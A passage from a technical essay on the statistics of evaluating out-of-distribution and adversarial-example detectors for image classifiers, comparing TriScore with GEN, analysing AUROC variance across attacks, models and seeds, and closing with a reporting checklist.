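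This form of Q assumes independent errors. If the attack sources share a normal set, SE_j should include only the part of DeLong's formula that comes from the attacks, because sampling error in the normal set shifts all of the AUROCs in much the same way.

Subtracting the average SE² from the variance between the AUROCs then gives a rough estimate of how much the attacks really differ. But the reference draw and the seed usually affect all attacks in a run, so you need more runs to average out their effects, even if you test many attacks.

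### TriScore's half-point lead

Gursoy and Mansard's results on Swin-T show how much these distinctions matter. TriScore, which weights its three signals separately for each image, had a mean AUROC of 65.91% over ten attacks, and GEN had 65.43%. Their spreads across the attacks were 4.5 and 5.5 points. These are the individual results (%), where PGD-BPDA is a 100-step version of PGD:

| Attack | TriScore | GEN | TriScore's lead |
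|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 69.83 | 67.92 | +1.91 |
| APGD-CE | 69.85 | 68.00 | +1.85 |
| BIM | 70.70 | 68.79 | +1.91 |
| PGD-BPDA | 67.20 | 65.33 | +1.87 |
| PGD | 62.87 | 61.69 | +1.18 |
| CW | 58.01 | 55.84 | +2.17 |
| DeepFool | 58.28 | 56.20 | +2.08 |
| FGSM | 68.70 | 70.53 | −1.83 |
| Square | 65.19 | 67.21 | −2.02 |
| Masked PGD | 68.46 | 72.78 | −4.32 |

Treating the ten attacks as a random sample, and the two detectors' results as unrelated, gives the lead a standard error of

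√((4.5² + 5.5²) / 10) = 2.2 points

But the same attacks tend to be hard for both detectors. With a correlation r between the two sets of results, the formula becomes

√((4.5² + 5.5² − 2r × 4.5 × 5.5) / 10)

which gives 0.8 points for r = 0.9. The actual correlation is 0.92, and computing the standard error directly from the ten leads gives 0.73. The lead of 0.48 points is smaller than this, and its 95% interval runs from −1.2 to 2.1.

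Gursoy and Mansard use a bootstrap of 500 draws that resamples images and keeps the ten attacks fixed. On Swin-T, they find that TriScore leads GEN by 0.44 points, with an interval from 0.07 to 0.82. Because the interval excludes zero, it supports the claim that TriScore has a higher mean AUROC on these ten attacks, for images like those in the test. This is consistent with the wider interval, which leaves open whether TriScore would still lead on a different selection of attacks.

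Even for these ten attacks, the lead is less certain than the bootstrap interval implies. The program resampled each attack's images independently, although the attacks alter images from the same collection. If the attacks share many originals, the interval is probably too narrow, and widening it by a fifth would make it include zero. Pairing the detectors also seems to have narrowed the interval very little. On all four networks, the interval for the lead is about as wide as it would be if the two detectors' errors were unrelated, which is surprising because both detectors use the classifier's logits.

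The choice of settings adds another kind of uncertainty. Redrawing TriScore's calibration images changed its mean AUROC by less than 0.1 points, but the number of logits it uses matters more. One part of TriScore compares the top logit with the next few, using the top five by default. Using the top three would have lowered the mean on Swin-T to 64.78%, below GEN's, and using the top ten would have raised it to 66.58%. Gursoy and Mansard fixed the default in advance rather than picking the best value afterwards, so the comparison is fair. But TriScore's lead is weak evidence that combining three signals beats GEN, because a small change in this setting can reverse it.

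### Ten attacks or five?

The heterogeneity test shows that TriScore's lead over GEN varies between attacks by more than chance would explain. Even if the lead on each attack had a sampling error of a full point, which is a high estimate for a test set this large, Q would be 48, well above the critical value of 16.9. TriScore is better on seven attacks and GEN on three, so the mean lead depends on how many attacks of each kind are included.

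AutoAttack, APGD-CE, BIM, PGD and PGD-BPDA are closely related, and CW and DeepFool both search for small changes to the image. If the first five count as one kind of attack, CW and DeepFool as another, and FGSM, Square and masked PGD as one kind each, GEN leads by 0.9 points. FGSM and masked PGD could also reasonably go in the first group, in which case TriScore leads by 0.2 points. The experiment therefore doesn't show which detector is better against attacks in general.

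Gursoy and Mansard also present TriScore's smaller spread as an advantage, but a paired test gives little evidence that its spread differs from GEN's (p-value of about 0.2). Part of GEN's larger spread comes from its best result, 72.78% on masked PGD, which is a strength rather than a weakness. The worst cases are a more useful comparison for an engineer. Both are on CW, where TriScore gets 58.0% and GEN gets 55.8%.

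A small spread across similar attacks is weak evidence about different ones, because five variations on one method would be expected to give similar results whether or not the detector generalises. Gursoy and Mansard attacked TriScore directly, using an attacker that knew the detector and tried to change the classifier's label while keeping TriScore's score low. On Swin-T, with the cut-off set for a 5% FPR, an attack that ignored the detector produced a wrong label and escaped detection on 16.3% of images. The attack that took the detector into account did both on 99.3%, a weakness that was not reflected in any of the intervals computed from the original ten attacks.

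If new attacks came from the same population as the ten, TriScore's lead over GEN on the next one would probably be between −5 and +6 points. Even this wide range is optimistic, because people design new attacks to exploit weaknesses that the old ones missed.

### Variation between models

Networks vary as well as attacks, and a claim that TriScore beats GEN on image classifiers in general rests on only four networks. TriScore's mean was higher on all four, but a sign test on four results can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.125.

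Krumpl and colleagues measured this kind of variation on ordinary outliers. They ran 21 detectors on each of 56 ResNet-50 models, all trained on ImageNet but in different ways, for example with altered images or against adversarial attacks. The eight outlier datasets fell into four categories: near, far, extreme (such as handwritten digits) and synthetic.

They then used a three-way analysis of variance to split the variance of AUROC between these factors. A main effect is the part that depends on one factor alone, such as when one detector is better than another on every model. An interaction is the part that depends on a combination of factors. If detector A scores 90% on model 1 and 80% on model 2, while detector B does the reverse, both detectors and both models average 85%, so all of the variance comes from the interaction.

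| Source of variance | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| Outlier category | 34.2 |
| Interaction of model and detector | 21.1 |
| Interaction of all three factors | 8.7 |
| Residual | 10.6 |
| Everything else | 25.4 |

The category of outlier affects AUROC most, which is a good reason to publish results by category. How well a detector suits a model has the second-largest effect, far larger than the main effect of either one. A benchmark with a single model can't separate this interaction from the detector's general quality. Krumpl and colleagues found that several detectors, including SCALE and ReAct, do best or nearly best on the standard ResNet-50, the kind of model on which their designers probably developed them.

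These percentages are specific to this experiment. When Krumpl and colleagues removed the near outliers, which are hard for every detector, the share for the interaction between model and detector rose to 33.4%. The study includes only one model per training method, so it can't separate the effect of the method from chance variation between training runs. None of the test inputs were adversarial, so the shares could be very different for attacks.

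In the same study, SCALE had the best mean rank over the 56 models, 5.15 out of 21, with a 95% interval from 4.08 to 6.22. GRAM, a 2020 detector that uses feature statistics from many layers, had a mean rank of 6.54, with an interval from 5.84 to 7.24. The interval widths imply that SCALE's rank varied by about 4.0 places between models and GRAM's by about 2.6. SCALE is therefore better on average, but GRAM's rank is more predictable on an untested model. A Friedman test, which compares ranks across all detectors at once, found clear differences but doesn't identify which pairs differ. Many of the 56 models are variants of the same training method, so intervals that treat them as independent are probably too narrow for a new kind of training.

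### Repeated splits and repeated seeds

Dual cross-validation, a method from Urrea-Castaño and colleagues, addresses another source of variation, the way the data are split. It divides outliers by class and keeps the proportions of normal classes the same in each part. With five parts, researchers build the detector's score on four and test it on the fifth, repeating the process for a total of five runs.

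To check dual cross-validation, the researchers first ran a larger set of experiments and recorded which detectors differed significantly. They then scored the method by how well it reproduced these findings, with 10 meaning perfect agreement. The highest score was 9.86. This is encouraging, but it is the best result, not an average, and it measures agreement with the researchers' own benchmark. The new outlier classes still come from a familiar dataset, so the test is easier than one with a new source.

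In five-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share three quarters of their data, so dividing the standard deviation of the five AUROCs by √5 usually underestimates the standard error of their mean.

Seeds lead to a different mistake. Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity*, tested detectors on CIFAR-10 models from three training runs. For each of six outlier datasets, they give the mean AUROC and its standard deviation over the runs. OpenMax, one of the older detectors, has deviations of 0.31, 0.28, 0.44, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.28 points. Its overall mean is 88.95%, with a deviation of 0.41. That figure matches the root mean square of the other six:

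√((0.31² + 0.28² + 0.44² + 0.45² + 0.60² + 0.28²) / 6) = 0.41

This is the typical deviation on one dataset. The overall mean should vary less, because a run that does badly on one dataset may do well on another. The right way to measure the mean's variation is to average the six AUROCs within each run, then take the standard deviation of the three averages.

The published figures are enough to show how large the difference is. The mean over the two near datasets has a deviation of 0.29, and the mean over the four far ones has 0.19. The overall mean is one third of the first plus two thirds of the second, so its deviation can't exceed

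0.29 / 3 + 2 × 0.19 / 3 = 0.22

which is about half of 0.41. For ODIN, the same argument gives at most 1.02, compared with the published 1.73.

Even the correct standard deviation describes how much single runs vary. The standard error of a mean over three runs is smaller by a factor of √3, or at most 0.13 points for OpenMax, though three runs are too few to estimate it well. It also covers only random variation between training runs, not the sampling of test images or the choice of the six datasets.

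Canevaro and colleagues use Welch's t-test to decide which detectors are statistically tied with the best one. If the test for the overall mean uses the inflated deviations, it will produce too many ties. Welch's test also assumes that the detectors' results are independent, although they come from the same three models. Subtracting one detector's AUROC from the other's for each model and testing the three differences would be more appropriate.

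### A short procedure for reporting

1. State what data each detector used, and which unusual inputs influenced its score, settings or cut-off. Roady, Hayes and colleagues (2019), in *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?*, tuned their detectors on Gaussian noise to keep the test outliers out of this step.
2. Publish the AUROC for every source, with the number of normal and unusual inputs, a standard error and the TPR at a fixed FPR. Keep different reference sets separate.
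3. Choose the main summary before running the test. A macro average over kinds of attack, with near-duplicates grouped together, is a sensible default, along with the worst case. Use a pooled AUROC only if one score and one cut-off will serve all the data.
4. Compare detectors on the same inputs with DeLong's paired test or a paired bootstrap, and resample related inputs together.
5. Repeat the whole experiment with new seeds and new reference draws. Compute the summary within each run before measuring how much it varies.
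6. Test whether the differences between attacks exceed the sampling error. If they do, describe where each detector wins instead of relying on the mean.
7. Say whether the conclusion is about the listed attacks or future ones. For future ones, treat each kind of attack as one observation, and add a held-out-source test and an attack designed against the detector.
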